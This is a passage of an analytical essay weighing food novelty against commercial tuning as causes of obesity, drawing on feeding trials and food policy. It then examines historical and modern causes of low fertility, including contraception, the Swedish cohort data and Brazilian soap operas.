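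Genes may also make islanders more prone to obesity when food is plentiful. Neel (1962) proposed in *Diabetes Mellitus: A "Thrifty" Genotype Rendered Detrimental by "Progress"?* that famines had favoured people who stored energy efficiently, and that the same genes now cause disease. Speakman (2008), in *Thrifty genes for obesity, an attractive but flawed idea*, objects that famines were too rare to favour fatter adults strongly, and killed mainly the very young and very old. If selection had been strong, he adds, nearly everyone would carry the genes and be fat. He suggests that genes for fatness became more common through random drift once predators no longer threatened slow, heavy people.

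Samoans provide a possible example of a thrifty gene. Minster and colleagues (2016), in *A thrifty variant in CREBRF strongly influences body mass index in Samoans*, found that about a quarter of Samoan copies of the CREBRF gene carry a variant almost unknown elsewhere. Each copy of the variant is associated with a body mass index about 1.4 units higher, yet carriers have a lower risk of diabetes, which does not fit well with Neel's account of the disease. Whichever account is right, genes can explain why some populations respond more strongly to abundant food, but not why obesity rose so fast.

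Japan is rich, its shops sell ready-made food at all hours, and its manufacturers compete fiercely to sell snacks, but only about 5 per cent of its adults are obese. In several Pacific countries, including Nauru and Tonga, the rate is above 60 per cent. Differences in genes, customary portions, walking and cooking could all contribute to this gap, and any estimate for the United States will be a poor guide to Japan or to these Pacific countries.

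### What engineering and marketing add

Oosterlinck and Segers list nine properties that make ultra-processed foods appealing: palatability, fast eating, energy density, variety, convenience, low cost, marketing, wide availability and long shelf life. They find that none is unique to these foods. Ultra-processed foods score higher on average and combine more of the properties at once. Oosterlinck and Segers regard them as an extension of cooking and fermentation rather than a break with the past.

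Low cost, convenience and shelf life would encourage eating even if nobody had studied customers' appetites. Companies select most directly by customers' responses when they choose flavours, varieties and marketing. American manufacturers, for example, launched about 1,626 product lines of salty snacks between 2002 and 2009 and kept those that sold. Advertising is also heavily concentrated on such foods. In 1997, US breakfast cereal makers spent $792 million on it and soft drink makers $549 million, compared with $105 million for fruit and vegetable producers.

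Ultra-processed food has supplied roughly 55 to 65 per cent of calories in the United States and Britain since about 2000, according to Oosterlinck and Segers, while American obesity has risen by 12 percentage points. This counts against blaming the recent rise in obesity on growth in ultra-processed food. However, the category may be too coarse to show the change, since a manufacturer can make a biscuit more tempting without altering its classification. People may also eat more of everything while the shares stay the same. Across 25 of the populations that McGrosky and colleagues studied, those that got more of their calories from ultra-processed food had more body fat, even after adjustment for development. That comparison cannot separate the effect of the recipes from the effect of price.

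A measure based on recipes gets closer to engineering. Fazzino and colleagues call a food hyper-palatable if it meets any of three thresholds:

- more than 25 per cent of calories from fat, and at least 0.30 per cent sodium by weight, as in many sausages
- more than 20 per cent of calories from fat and more than 20 per cent from sugar, as in cake
- more than 40 per cent of calories from carbohydrates, and at least 0.20 per cent sodium by weight, as in pretzels

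Fazzino, Jun and colleagues (2023), in *US tobacco companies selectively disseminated hyper-palatable foods into the US food system*, used these thresholds to compare foods from tobacco-owned brands with foods from other brands. Philip Morris bought General Foods in 1985 and Kraft in 1988, and R. J. Reynolds bought Nabisco in 1985. Between 1988 and 2001, foods from tobacco-owned brands were 29 per cent more likely to be hyper-palatable through fat and sodium, and 80 per cent more likely through carbohydrates and sodium. By 2018 the difference had disappeared, because more than three-quarters of foods in both groups met at least one threshold.

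The timing fits the idea that tobacco companies spread such recipes and rivals copied them, as they had copied Marlboro's use of ammonia. But the companies may have bought brands that were already saltier, and foods elsewhere may have become hyper-palatable for other reasons. The study did not measure how much people ate or weighed. For drinks, company documents give better evidence of intent. *Tobacco industry involvement in children's sugary drinks market* (Nguyen and colleagues, 2019) found that both companies applied colours, flavours and marketing methods developed for cigarettes to children's drinks.

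Laws that restrict marketing come closer to removing the optimiser. Quebec bans advertising aimed at children, and a study by Dhar and Baylis, which Oosterlinck and Segers cite, found that the ban made households there 13 per cent less likely to buy fast food. The study did not measure weight.

Chile went further in 2016, when it required black warning labels on foods high in sugar, salt, saturated fat or calories, banned advertising them to children and removed them from schools. Taillie, Bercholz and colleagues (2021), in *Changes in food purchases after the Chilean policies*, followed about 2,400 urban households and compared their purchases with the trend before the law. Calories bought from labelled products fell by 24 per cent, or 49 a day per person. People bought more of other foods, so total calories bought fell by only 16 a day, or 3.5 per cent.

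By Hall and colleagues' rule of thumb, a lasting cut of 16 calories a day would reduce an adult's weight by about 0.7 kilograms, compared with the 8.6 kilograms that Americans had gained. Nobody weighed the people in the households, and purchases for the home leave out restaurant meals. The national trend can't show the law's effect on weight either, because schools closed in 2020 and childhood obesity jumped. The law also left prices, most recipes and advertising to adults untouched, so its effect is a minimum estimate of the combined effect of everything companies do.

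Lawsuits in American courts could eventually force the release of internal records like those that exposed the tobacco industry, but they have made little progress. Bryce Martinez, who developed type 2 diabetes and fatty liver disease at 16, sued 11 food companies in December 2024, accusing them of designing their products to be addictive. A federal judge in Philadelphia dismissed the case in August 2025 because the complaint didn't specify which products he had eaten, when, or how much. In December 2025, the city of San Francisco sued 10 manufacturers, alleging that they had deceived the public and caused a public nuisance. By the end of that year, no court had held a trial on whether food companies engineered their products to cause overeating.

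### Estimates for the four scenarios

The ranges below are for American adults, and the cases above give them unequal support.

| Scenario | Obese adults | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| **Neither cause** | 1–5% | Obesity was rare in the United States in the 1800s and is still rare in traditional farming and foraging communities, as McGrosky and colleagues note. |
| **Novelty only** | 14–40% | Cuba's rate before its crisis sets the lower end. The upper end allows exploitation only an effect about the size of Chile's law. |
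| **Exploitation only** | No estimate | Companies do not perfect snacks for people who can seldom afford them. |
| **Both causes** | About 42% | NHANES, 2017–18 |

The upper end for novelty alone depends on a rough conversion from weight to obesity rates. Between the early 1970s and about 2000, American adults gained 8.6 kilograms and obesity rose by about 16 percentage points, or nearly 2 points per kilogram. Losing 0.7 kilograms would reduce obesity by a little over one point, from 42 per cent to just under 41, which is rounded down to about 40. The lower end assumes that Americans would respond to plentiful food much as Cubans did.

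If 3 per cent of adults would be obese with neither cause, the rise to explain is 39 points. Removing exploitation would undo between 2 and 28 of those points, or about 5 to 72 per cent of the rise. The range is wide almost entirely because the obesity rate under novelty alone is uncertain. There is no figure for exploitation alone, so we cannot calculate a Shapley split between the two causes or estimate how many people became obese only because both were present.

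## Obesity in controlled feeding trials

Comparisons between countries gave estimates for novelty alone ranging from 14 to 40 per cent. In feeding trials, which allow closer control, researchers serve volunteers more food than they need, vary the kind of food, and weigh the leftovers. The trials measure calories eaten or weight gained over a short period, so comparing their results with the rise in American obesity requires some further calculation.

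### The 2019 trial

Most recent work starts from a trial that Kevin Hall led at the US National Institutes of Health, *Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain* (Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues, 2019). Ten men and 10 women stayed on a ward for 28 days and spent two weeks on an ultra-processed diet and two weeks on an unprocessed one, in random order. The meals and snacks contained twice the calories each person needed, and participants could eat as much or as little as they liked. Ultra-processed foods such as canned ravioli, muffins and crisps supplied about four-fifths of the calories in the ultra-processed diet and none in the unprocessed diet, which relied on foods such as nuts, fruit, yoghurt and salads with grilled chicken.

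People ate 508 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet than on the unprocessed one. They gained 0.9 kilograms on the ultra-processed diet and lost 0.9 kilograms on the unprocessed one, though some of the change was probably water, since they ate more salt on the ultra-processed diet. All the extra calories came from carbohydrate and fat, while protein intake stayed the same.

Participants did not buy or prepare their food and did not know the brands, as Hall explains in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *This scientist studies ultra-processed foods. Here’s what he eats in a day* (2025). The 508 calories therefore do not include any effect of advertising, price or convenience. Outside the ward, price would also push people toward ultra-processed food, because the ingredients for a week of ultra-processed meals cost $106, compared with $151 for the unprocessed ones.

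The gap in intake between the diets is more than twice the roughly 215 extra calories a day that sustain Americans' weight gain. By the rule of thumb applied earlier to Chile's food law, a lasting gap of this size would add about 21 kilograms to an adult's weight. The effect on the ward may fade with time. Intake on the ultra-processed diet fell by about 25 calories each day, and in the second week of each diet the gap was 459 calories a day. The contrast was also extreme, since participants switched between a diet with no ultra-processed food and one with far more than most Americans eat.

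The gap also disappeared on the one day a week that each participant spent in a sealed chamber that measured energy use. Staff served a menu reserved for those days, and intake averaged 2,651 calories on the ultra-processed diet and 2,627 on the unprocessed one. Being shut in a chamber may change how people eat, but the effect may also depend on which dishes are on the menu.

Hall and colleagues had tried to match the diets on everything except processing, including calories, sugar, fat, salt, fibre and energy density (calories per gram). The energy densities matched only when drinks were counted. Ultra-processed meals contain little fibre, so the researchers dissolved fibre supplements in drinks, and the weight of the drinks lowered the average. Without drinks, the ultra-processed meals had 1.96 calories per gram and the unprocessed meals 1.06. The solid food is the better comparison because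 drinks do little to make people feel full.

Two other differences could have contributed. The ultra-processed diet had slightly less protein, and people may keep eating until they have had enough protein. Hall and colleagues calculated that this could explain at most about half of the gap in calorie intake. Participants also ate the ultra-processed meals faster, perhaps because softer food needs less chewing.

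Participants did not rate the ultra-processed meals as clearly more pleasant, since the average ratings differed by only 4.8 points on a 100-point scale, which could be due to chance. This counts against the idea that companies make people overeat simply by making food taste better than good home cooking. Companies could still tune recipes to keep people eating without making them like the meals more.

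### Four diets and three steps

Fazzino and colleagues later analysed 1,635 meals from the trial and found that energy density and hyper-palatable foods were both associated with eating more. The NIH team then designed a second trial to vary both. Each participant spends a week on each of four diets in a balanced order, with about 6,000 calories on offer every day. Hall's slides from late 2024, *Unraveling the Mechanisms of Ultra-processed Foods*, give the diets' average composition. The densities in the table exclude drinks.

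| Diet | Calories from ultra-processed food | Calories from hyper-palatable food | Calories per gram |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Minimally processed** | 0% | 53% | 0.99 |
| **Ultra-processed, both features low** | 81% | 55% | 1.01 |
| **Ultra-processed, dense only** | 80% | 56% | 1.90 |
| **Ultra-processed, both features high** | 88% | 74% | 1.95 |

The slides report results for the first 18 of 36 planned participants, with gaps between diets of about 1,000, 630, 200 and 170 calories a day. A *Wall Street Journal* report on the trial, reprinted in the Greek newspaper *To Vima*, identifies two of these gaps. People ate about 1,000 calories a day more on the diet with both features high than on the minimally processed diet, and about 170 more on the ultra-processed diet with both features low.

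The other two gaps are less clearly labelled. In her post *Ultra-processed foods and calories*, Nestle (2024), a nutrition scientist to whom Hall sent the slides, takes 200 as the gap between the two dense diets and 630 as the gap between the ultra-processed diets with both features high and with both low. But the latter gap should be 830, because intake on those two diets exceeded intake on the minimally processed one by 1,000 and 170. The figures fit together if 630 is instead the gap between the dense-only diet and the one with both features low. Intake would then rise in steps of 170, 630 and 200 from the minimally processed diet to the one people overate most.

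| Step | Extra calories a day | Share of the total | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch to ultra-processed food, with both features kept low | 170 | 17% | 0.11 |
| Raise energy density | 630 | 63% | Below 0.0001 |
| Add hyper-palatable foods | 200 | 20% | 0.07 |

The P value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the diets made no difference. Only the energy density step is clearly larger than chance would produce, and 18 people are too few to conclude much about the other two.

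The shares also depend on the order of the steps, as they did in the invented country. Hall's team added hyper-palatable foods to meals that were already dense, and the same foods might add more or fewer than 200 calories to meals with plenty of water. Processing, density and hyper-palatability can be combined in eight ways, and the trial served only four of them, so nobody can calculate a Shapley split of the 1,000 calories from its results.

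"Low" in hyper-palatable foods is a relative term here. These foods still supplied 53 per cent of the calories in the minimally processed diet, because the definition covers much ordinary cooking, including salted home-made bread, which easily passes the threshold for carbohydrate and sodium. The 200 calories are therefore the effect of raising the share from 56 to 74 per cent. The trial cannot show what would happen without hyper-palatable foods.

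Appetite, pleasantness and eating speed did not differ significantly between the diets, even though intake differed by hundreds of calories. Weight changes followed intake. To Vima reports that participants gained about one pound in a week on the diet with both features high, and lost half a pound on either the minimally processed diet or the ultra-processed diet with both features low. Hall put the gain at about two pounds in an interview with Liebman of the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a US consumer group. According to the slides, only the minimally processed diet reduced body fat.

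The gap of 1,000 calories is twice the gap in the 2019 trial. This may be because each diet lasted only a week, and the gap in the 2019 trial was widest at the start.

These figures are provisional. A copy of the trial's registration, *Effect of Ultra-processed Versus Unprocessed Diets on Energy Metabolism*, lists the trial as completed in August 2025 with 66 people enrolled. The plan was for 36, and the 66 may include people who never finished. In October 2025 Hall told The Philadelphia Inquirer that his team was still writing up the results. In *Probing the Gray Areas of UPF Research*, an interview with the Institute of Food Technologists, he confirms the main pattern without giving figures. People overate on the diet high in both features, and lowering both prevented this, even with 80 per cent of calories from ultra-processed food.

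### Why a feature is not a cause

We cannot tell from the table of steps whether novelty or exploitation is responsible, because the trial varied the properties of food, and the two explanations differ over why food has those properties. The results are therefore not enough to classify density as novelty and hyper-palatable recipes as exploitation.

Hall's explanation for calorie density is that manufacturers remove water because moist food spoils, and this concentrates the calories. Dry food is also lighter to transport. By the three questions about selection, measure and gain, a cracker that a company dried to make it last is a case of novelty, because the measure was shelf life and the extra calories per gram were a by-product. The same cracker would be a case of exploitation if the company had tried a moist and a dry version and kept the dry one because tasters finished the packet, though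 a volunteer on the ward would eat the same amount either way.

Shelf life probably explains much of the calorie density of packaged foods, since sailors ate hard biscuit about as dense as a modern cracker long before companies ran taste panels. But it cannot explain why dense products sell so well compared with other foods that keep. Canned beans last for years at roughly one calorie per gram, and the trial's designers had no trouble assembling a low-density diet from packaged foods. Shops may stock more crisps than canned beans because crisps are handier, or because people buy them again sooner. If the second reason is right, the density of the foods on sale partly reflects customers' appetites.

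Companies tune hyper-palatable recipes, but cooks found many of the same combinations themselves, and a homemade pastry can meet the same thresholds for hyper-palatability as a factory-made one. A recipe that a company copied from home cooking and never adjusted should be classified as self-directed search.

If density is entirely a by-product and companies tuned all the extra hyper-palatable food, exploitation accounts for 200 of the 1,000 calories, or 20 per cent. If companies also kept dense recipes because people ate more of them, the share could be above 80 per cent. If they copied the hyper-palatable recipes from home cooks, it could be close to zero. The final results will make the three steps more precise but won't narrow this range, which depends on the history of the products.

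The trial doesn't support the claim that salty, fatty recipes explain the obesity epidemic, even though the 200-calorie difference is close to the 215 calories that sustain Americans' weight gain. The difference is barely distinguishable from zero and comes from single weeks on a ward. American shoppers also did not go from a diet with 56 per cent hyper-palatable food to one with 74 per cent and keep everything else the same.

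The minimally processed diet kept some of what is new about modern food, because it was free, abundant and ready to eat, and people still lost weight on it. But it left out the cheap refined products that made Cubans' diets ample before 1990. Switching from ultra-processed to minimally processed food removes both the recipes that companies tuned and much of what was new about factory food. The calorie gap between the diets is therefore better read as an upper limit on how much the tuned recipes could have raised intake on the ward, provided that none of the other differences reduced intake on the ultra-processed diet.

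### When other features are equal

If energy density and recipes explain most of the overeating, ultra-processed food that matches other food on both should cause little of it. A Virginia Tech trial came close to testing this. *The Influence of Ultraprocessed Food Consumption on Energy Intake in Emerging Adulthood* (2025) describes how 27 people aged 18 to 25 spent two weeks on a diet with 81 per cent of calories from ultra-processed food and two weeks on one with none, eating only enough to maintain their weight. According to SciTechDaily's *Ultra-Processed Foods May Be Rewiring Young Americans To Overeat*, the team matched the diets on 22 characteristics, including energy density, fibre, added sugar and many vitamins.

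After each diet, participants ate as much as they liked at a breakfast buffet. Overall, they ate no more after the ultra-processed diet. Those aged 18 to 21 did eat more, unlike those aged 22 to 25, but splitting 27 people by age leaves such small groups that this difference needs to be replicated. The buffet also tested something narrower than the NIH trials did. It measured whether two weeks of ultra-processed food changed how much people ate afterwards, but not how much they would have eaten during those weeks if they had been free to choose.

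A small Japanese trial suggested that chewing affects how much people eat. Its nine volunteers ate 813 more calories a day during a week of ultra-processed food than during a week of minimally processed food (CNN, 2024), and Nestle notes that the researchers attributed the difference to less chewing. *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets* (Forde, Heuven and colleagues, 2025) reports a Dutch trial in which 41 people ate two diets for two weeks each. Both diets had the same energy density and got about 95 per cent of their calories from commercially available ultra-processed foods, but one consisted of foods with textures that people eat slowly.

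People ate 369 fewer calories a day on the slow diet, and the gap did not shrink over the two weeks. They liked both diets about equally. Fat made up 22 per cent of calories on the slow diet and 33 per cent on the other, but the researchers report that this did not account for the result. Body fat fell by 0.43 kilograms on the slow diet, but body weight did not differ between the two, which is surprising given the difference in calories.

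In the second NIH trial, people ate at the same speed on every diet, so speed can't have produced the 630-calorie difference linked to density. Texture and density may each be enough to change intake. *The sustained effect of texture-based eating rate on food intake* reports an 11-day trial. It concludes from earlier experiments that texture matters more than the degree of processing, and suggests lowering eating speed and density together. Texture has the same mixed history as density. A factory may make bread soft because soft dough runs well through its machines or because customers prefer it, and people will eat it quickly either way.

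Brunstrom, Schatzker and colleagues (2025), in *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake*, reanalysed the 2019 data to find out why people ate fewer calories on the unprocessed diet. They looked at each item in the meals, leaving out drinks and snacks. On the unprocessed diet, people ate 330 fewer calories a day from meals but 57 per cent more food by weight. More than half of that weight came from items with less than one calorie per gram, mostly fruit and vegetables.

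On average, an unprocessed meal weighed 666 grams and contained 719 calories. The same weight of ultra-processed food, at 1.96 calories per gram, would have contained about 1,300, but people stopped at 424 grams, or about 830 calories. They therefore offset roughly four-fifths of the difference in calorie density, and the overeating came from the remaining fifth. *Time to revisit the passive overconsumption hypothesis*, an earlier reanalysis of the same meals, had argued that people are sensitive to the calories in energy-rich food.

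Brunstrom and colleagues offer two explanations for the lower intake. One is the balance of carbohydrate and fat, because people find foods that combine the two especially rewarding. They measure it with a blend index,

*B* = 1 − |2*x* − 1|

where *x* is the share of carbohydrate in the calories from carbohydrate and fat together. A food with equal calories from each scores 1, and one with only carbohydrate or only fat scores 0. At lunch, the ultra-processed items people ate averaged 0.65 and the unprocessed ones 0.43. People combined items to get a better balance, as one might put cheese on a cracker, but their unprocessed lunches still scored lower as whole meals, at 0.74 compared with 0.82.

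Brunstrom and colleagues' other explanation is that people seek vitamins and minerals as well as calories. Fruit and vegetables are rich in these nutrients and low in calories, so someone who eats them for the nutrients fills up on few calories. The paper calls this "micronutrient deleveraging". If they are right, ultra-processed diets may cause overeating partly because they lack these foods, which fits novelty better than exploitation.

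The evidence for that idea is weak so far. Participants ate 99 per cent of the blueberries and 25 per cent of the side salad, though portion sizes complicate the comparison. A preference for sweet food would predict that pattern as well as a search for vitamins does. The analysis also came after the trial, and nobody had varied the vitamin content while holding the rest of the meal constant.

### Longer trials in ordinary life

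People may eat differently on a ward, so it matters whether the gap also appears at home. Samuel Dicken and colleagues at University College London delivered food to 55 adults, who ate a minimally processed diet and an ultra-processed diet for eight weeks each. Both diets followed British healthy-eating guidelines. *Ultra-processed foods and cardiometabolic risk*, a review, reports that participants lost 2 per cent of their weight on the minimally processed diet and 1 per cent on the other. Hall, a co-author of the trial, told Liebman the losses were about four pounds and two pounds.

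If the two-pound difference was mostly fat, it corresponds to roughly 125 calories a day over eight weeks, about a quarter of the gap in the 2019 ward trial. A smaller difference would be expected, since participants at home could eat other things and both diets were healthier than typical ultra-processed meals. The minimally processed diet was also lower in energy density, so the whole difference can't be attributed to processing. People lost weight even on the ultra-processed diet, perhaps because it was better than what they had been eating.

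A trial by Preston and colleagues found no significant difference in intake between two diets. *A Critical Review of the Science on "Highly" Processed Food Intake* describes the trial, in which 43 men ate each diet for three weeks. Ultra-processed food supplied 77 per cent of calories in one diet and about 1 per cent in the other. The men lost weight on the second diet, and their weight did not change significantly on the first. But the researchers had no objective check on what the men ate at home. They also assigned some men to adequate calories and others to excess calories, and a trial that sets intake targets is a poor test of how much people overeat.

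### Does processing itself matter?

Together, the trials give little support to the view that processing makes people overeat through some property beyond density, texture and recipe. After Hall's team matched density and hyper-palatable food, the remaining gap was about 170 calories and could be chance, and the Virginia Tech buffet found no overall difference. Hall told Liebman that additives do not seem very important for overeating, since the ultra-processed diet low in both density and hyper-palatable food still contained many dyes, preservatives and emulsifiers, but he had not tested additives separately.

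Processing may still affect the body in other ways. Another Virginia Tech study gave healthy adults two 300-calorie meals with nearly identical amounts of carbohydrate, fat, protein, water and salt. SciTechDaily's *Same Calories, Same Nutrients* reports that insulin rose more after the ultra-processed meal. The meals' protein came from different sources, which could explain the difference, and the researchers did not measure whether people later ate more.

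A broader reply is that matching the diets removes much of what people object to in ultra-processed food. Shoppers buy what companies sell, which on average is more calorie-dense and softer than home cooking, not versions that a dietitian has diluted to one calorie per gram. This reply is reasonable for dietary advice, because avoiding the whole category would also avoid most of the features that lead to overeating. It is less useful for finding the cause, because the category doesn't separate drying food for shelf life from tuning it for appetite.

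### Testing tuning directly

The simplest addition to the NIH design would be a minimally processed but energy-dense diet, with nuts, cheese, dried fruit and roast meat. This would show whether the 630-calorie difference depends on the food being factory-made. If people overate energy-dense home cooking by about as much, density would be the cause regardless of processing.

Even that trial would not show why food became dense. To find out, researchers would have to control how recipes are selected. They could give two teams of food technologists the same ingredients, budget and number of attempts to develop crackers, ready meals and desserts. One team would keep the versions that stayed safe and edible longest at the lowest cost. Among the versions that met the same standards, the other team would keep those that tasters ate most of. A separate group of volunteers would then live on each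 set of foods for several weeks, without knowing which was which.

The difference in intake would measure the effect of tuning alone, because both sets of foods would be cheap, durable and factory-made. The density of the first team's foods would count as novelty, and only any density the second team added would count as exploitation. Researchers could then ask volunteers whether they had eaten more than they wanted to, since eating more is exploitation only if it goes against the eater's interests. A team working for a few months would probably tune foods less effectively than a company with decades of sales data, so the result would be a minimum estimate of how much commercial tuning increases intake.

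Such a trial would need to be large. Forde and colleagues calculated that 39 people were enough to detect a difference of 130 calories a day when each person tries both diets. Halving the difference quadruples the number of people required, so detecting 65 calories a day would take about 156. A lasting effect of 24 calories a day, which amounts to about a kilogram of body weight, would matter across a population, but a feeding trial would need more than a thousand people to detect it.

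## Low fertility

Researchers cannot randomly assign couples to want children, so the evidence on low fertility comes from birth registers, surveys and the uneven spread of new products, not from controlled studies like those that measure what volunteers eat on a ward. Unlike obesity, low fertility also raises the question of whether evolved motives are failing at all.

### Can small families leave more descendants?

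Parents have limited money and time to divide among their children. A couple with five children who can each raise one child will have five grandchildren, while a couple with two children who can each raise three will have six. Several evolutionary researchers have built models on this idea, in which a small family raises long-run fitness because its wealth passes down the generations. *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I* notes that much of the early work was theoretical. *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation* gives reasons why extra children might take more of their parents' money and time in modern societies. Children no longer help to produce food, relatives who might help live further away, and skilled jobs require long schooling.

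The anthropologist Hillard Kaplan proposed instead that low fertility is maladaptive. On his account, selection made people want wealth and status because these used to predict how many of their children would survive and reproduce. Today nearly all children survive and few people are too poor to have any, but parents can spend almost without limit on education and careers. Wealth and status would then be failed proxies for fitness, as sweetness is for nutrition.

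Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012) tested the two accounts in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, using records of 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital in Sweden between 1915 and 1929. They linked these people to their parents and to all registered descendants up to 2009.

Children from one- or two-child families had school marks about a third of a standard deviation higher than children from families with seven or more, and their family income as adults was about a fifth higher. The benefits were largest where the parents already had high-status jobs. Most of these advantages also appeared, in weaker form, among the grandchildren and great-grandchildren.

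To measure fitness, Goodman and colleagues estimated how many more children each living descendant would have, multiplied that number by the share of genes the descendant had inherited from the cohort member, and added up the results. For example, a cohort member might have a 60-year-old son who is expected to have no more children and a childless granddaughter who is expected to have 1.6. The cohort member's fitness is then 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 1.6 = 0.4.

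High status and few siblings did not raise the reproductive success of later generations, and people with more children had higher long-term fitness. Bolund et al. (2017) summarise the Swedish result as showing that high fertility did not harm the survival, mating or reproduction of grandchildren and great-grandchildren.

Sweden has a generous welfare state, so wealth might matter more for survival elsewhere. Many great-grandchildren were still young in 2009, and the fitness scores were calculated as if Swedish birth and death rates stayed at that year's levels. A famine or epidemic could one day favour the rich descendants of small families. But low fertility would be adaptive only if it brought a benefit large enough to make up for having fewer children. Four generations of records show no sign of one, so low fertility is a failure by the standard of fitness.

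### Birth rates today

The total fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have if current birth rates by age held all her life. A population needs a rate of about 2.1 to replace itself without immigration. In 2023, 37 of the 38 OECD countries, most of them rich, were below that rate, according to World Bank figures in *Wide and Shallow* (Hudson and Moscoso Boedo, 2026).

| | 2007 | 2023 |
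|---|---|---|
| **Median OECD country** | 1.71 | 1.44 |
| **United States** | 2.12 | 1.62 |

South Korea had the lowest fertility rate in the group in 2023, at 0.72 births per woman, and Israel had the highest, at 2.85. The world rate was 2.20.

The total fertility rate exaggerates the decline when women postpone births, because this year's figure does not include the births they will have later. The demographers John Bongaarts and Griffith Feeney proposed in 1998 dividing the rate by 1 − *r*, where *r* is the yearly rise in the average age of mothers at each order of birth. If that age rises by a tenth of a year annually, the American rate of 1.62 becomes 1.62 / 0.9 = 1.8. Postponement can explain part of the recent fall, but the adjusted rate would still be below replacement.

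Low fertility can also be judged by whether people have as many children as they want. In a 2023 Gallup poll, Americans said the ideal family has 2.7 children on average, about one more than women now have. People may not plan to have the number they call ideal, and they may ignore the costs when they name it. Still, a gap that large suggests that some people have fewer children than they would like. Some of the recent decline is welcome, however. Myers and Hooper (2026) note in *Is the iPhone Birth Control?* that the American fall is sharpest among young women and in unintended births. Between 2007 and 2024 the birth rate fell by 70 per cent at ages 15 to 19, while it rose by 14 per cent at ages 35 to 39.

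### Small families before the Pill

A common explanation for low fertility is that people evolved to desire sex, which led to children until modern contraception broke the link. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* lists this as the "adaptive lag" hypothesis. If it were the full explanation, birth rates should have stayed high until modern contraceptives arrived.

French couples began to have fewer children in the second half of the eighteenth century, and the total fertility rate dropped from around five to about three and a half by 1850. In most of Europe, the decline began later in the nineteenth century, according to *Maternal Risk of Breeding Failure Remained Low throughout the Demographic Transitions*. Demographers call this shift, from more than five children per woman to fewer than three, the first demographic transition. The second, which began around 1970, is a shift towards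 having a first child at around 30, often with fertility below replacement.

Fertility in England and Sweden was already below 2.1 children per woman in the 1930s, a generation before the Pill. People in the Uppsala cohort had 1.7 children on average, counting people who had none, and the oldest had nearly finished having children when the Pill appeared. In the United States, white women had about seven children each in 1800, and women of all races averaged a little over two in the 1930s.

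These couples relied mainly on withdrawal, abstinence and abortion, and later on condoms and diaphragms. Withdrawal is unreliable for any one act of sex, but it greatly reduces births over twenty years. Historians disagree about why the French wanted smaller families so early. Some point to the weakening of the Church, and others to inheritance laws that divided a farm among all the children. Falling child mortality can explain the decline in births elsewhere, because parents needed fewer births to raise the same number of adults. It fits France less well, because births there began to fall while many children still died.

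### What modern contraceptives added

Comparing how many children women have with how many they want gives a rough test of how much contraception matters. Pritchett (1994), in *Desired Fertility and the Impact of Population Policies*, compared the two across developing countries. Differences in the number of children women wanted accounted for about 90 per cent of the differences in total fertility, and contraceptive use had little further effect after he controlled for desired fertility.

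Women with many children may tell an interviewer that they wanted them all, which would inflate this figure. Pritchett addressed this by using several measures of desire, including one based on whether a woman wants another child, but women's wishes may also depend on what they believe is possible. Comparing countries can also miss the role of technology at a particular moment, because the same wish for two children leads to different family sizes with and without reliable contraception.

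A programme in Matlab, a rural district of Bangladesh, tested this directly. From 1977, female health workers visited married women at home about every two weeks in roughly half of the villages and offered a choice of contraceptives. The other villages had only the ordinary government services. The share of women using contraception in the programme villages rose from under a tenth to about a third within 18 months. Joshi and Schultz (2007) found in *Family Planning as an Investment in Development* that fertility in the programme villages was about 15 per cent lower than in the comparison villages in 1982, and that the gap lasted until 1996.

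Fifteen per cent of about six children per woman is roughly one child. Fertility across Bangladesh fell by about three children per woman between the mid-1970s and the mid-1990s, so a programme as thorough as Matlab's could account for about a third of a fall of that size. This may understate the role of contraceptives, because women in the comparison villages could also get them. It may also overstate their role, because the programme was far more intensive than most governments could afford, and some of its effect may have come from the health care it added for mothers and children.

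Some American states had banned the sale of contraceptives since the nineteenth century, and the Supreme Court struck down Connecticut's ban on their use in 1965. In *"Momma's Got the Pill"* (2010), the economist Martha Bailey compared married women's births in states with and without sales bans after the Pill arrived. She estimated that the Pill could account for as much as 40 per cent of the fall in marital fertility between 1955 and 1965. American fertility was near its baby-boom peak in 1955 and started to fall in 1958, two years before regulators approved the Pill, so the Pill accelerated a decline that had already begun.

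In *More Power to the Pill*, Bailey (2006) compared states that began letting unmarried women under 21 obtain the Pill without a parent's consent in different years. Early access made a first birth before age 22 less likely and increased women's paid work. This is evidence more about when women have children than about how many they have. In *The Power of Abortion Policy* (2017), Caitlin Myers found little evidence that young women's access to the Pill had a large effect on marriage and motherhood, and attributed the delay in both mainly to legal abortion.

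| Evidence | Due to contraceptive technology | Due to wanting fewer children |
|---|---|---|
| **France before 1850** | Almost none | Almost all |
| **Pritchett's country comparison** | About a tenth at most | About nine-tenths |
| **Matlab, if extended nationally** | About a third of the fall | Much of the rest |
| **Bailey on sales bans, 1955–65** | Up to 40% of the fall in marital fertility | Part of the remaining 60% or more |

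The shares of the decline due to contraception and to the wish for smaller families overlap, as the shares did for obesity. Modern contraceptives have little effect on the family size of a couple who want six children, and a couple who want two but have no good method may end up with three or four. Technology therefore matters most in the decades after people begin to want smaller families. But in France and in the 1930s, people wanted smaller families and did not have the Pill, and fertility still fell most of the way to today's levels. No comparable country combined the Pill and a strong wish for large families with low fertility.

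People developed contraception to control their own fertility. The main things to explain are why they came to want fewer children and whether anyone searched for ways to make them want fewer.

### Soap operas

Exploitation by television is a promising explanation, because broadcasters select programmes by audience response. La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2012), in *Soap Operas and Fertility*, studied Brazil, where fertility fell from 6.3 children per woman in 1960 to 2.3 in 2000 without a government programme to limit births. One network, Rede Globo, dominated soap operas and gradually extended its signal from 1965. In 115 of its soap operas, 72 per cent of the main female characters aged 50 or under had no children, and another 21 per cent had one.

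Women's chance of giving birth in a given year fell by about half a percentage point, or 5 per cent of the average, once the signal reached their area. The effect was larger among poorer women and those in the middle or later part of their childbearing years, so the programmes seem to have encouraged women to stop having children earlier. Parents in covered areas were also more likely to name babies after soap opera characters, which makes it more likely that the programmes themselves had an influence. Jensen and Oster (2009), in *The Power of TV*, found that fertility also fell when cable television reached villages in India.

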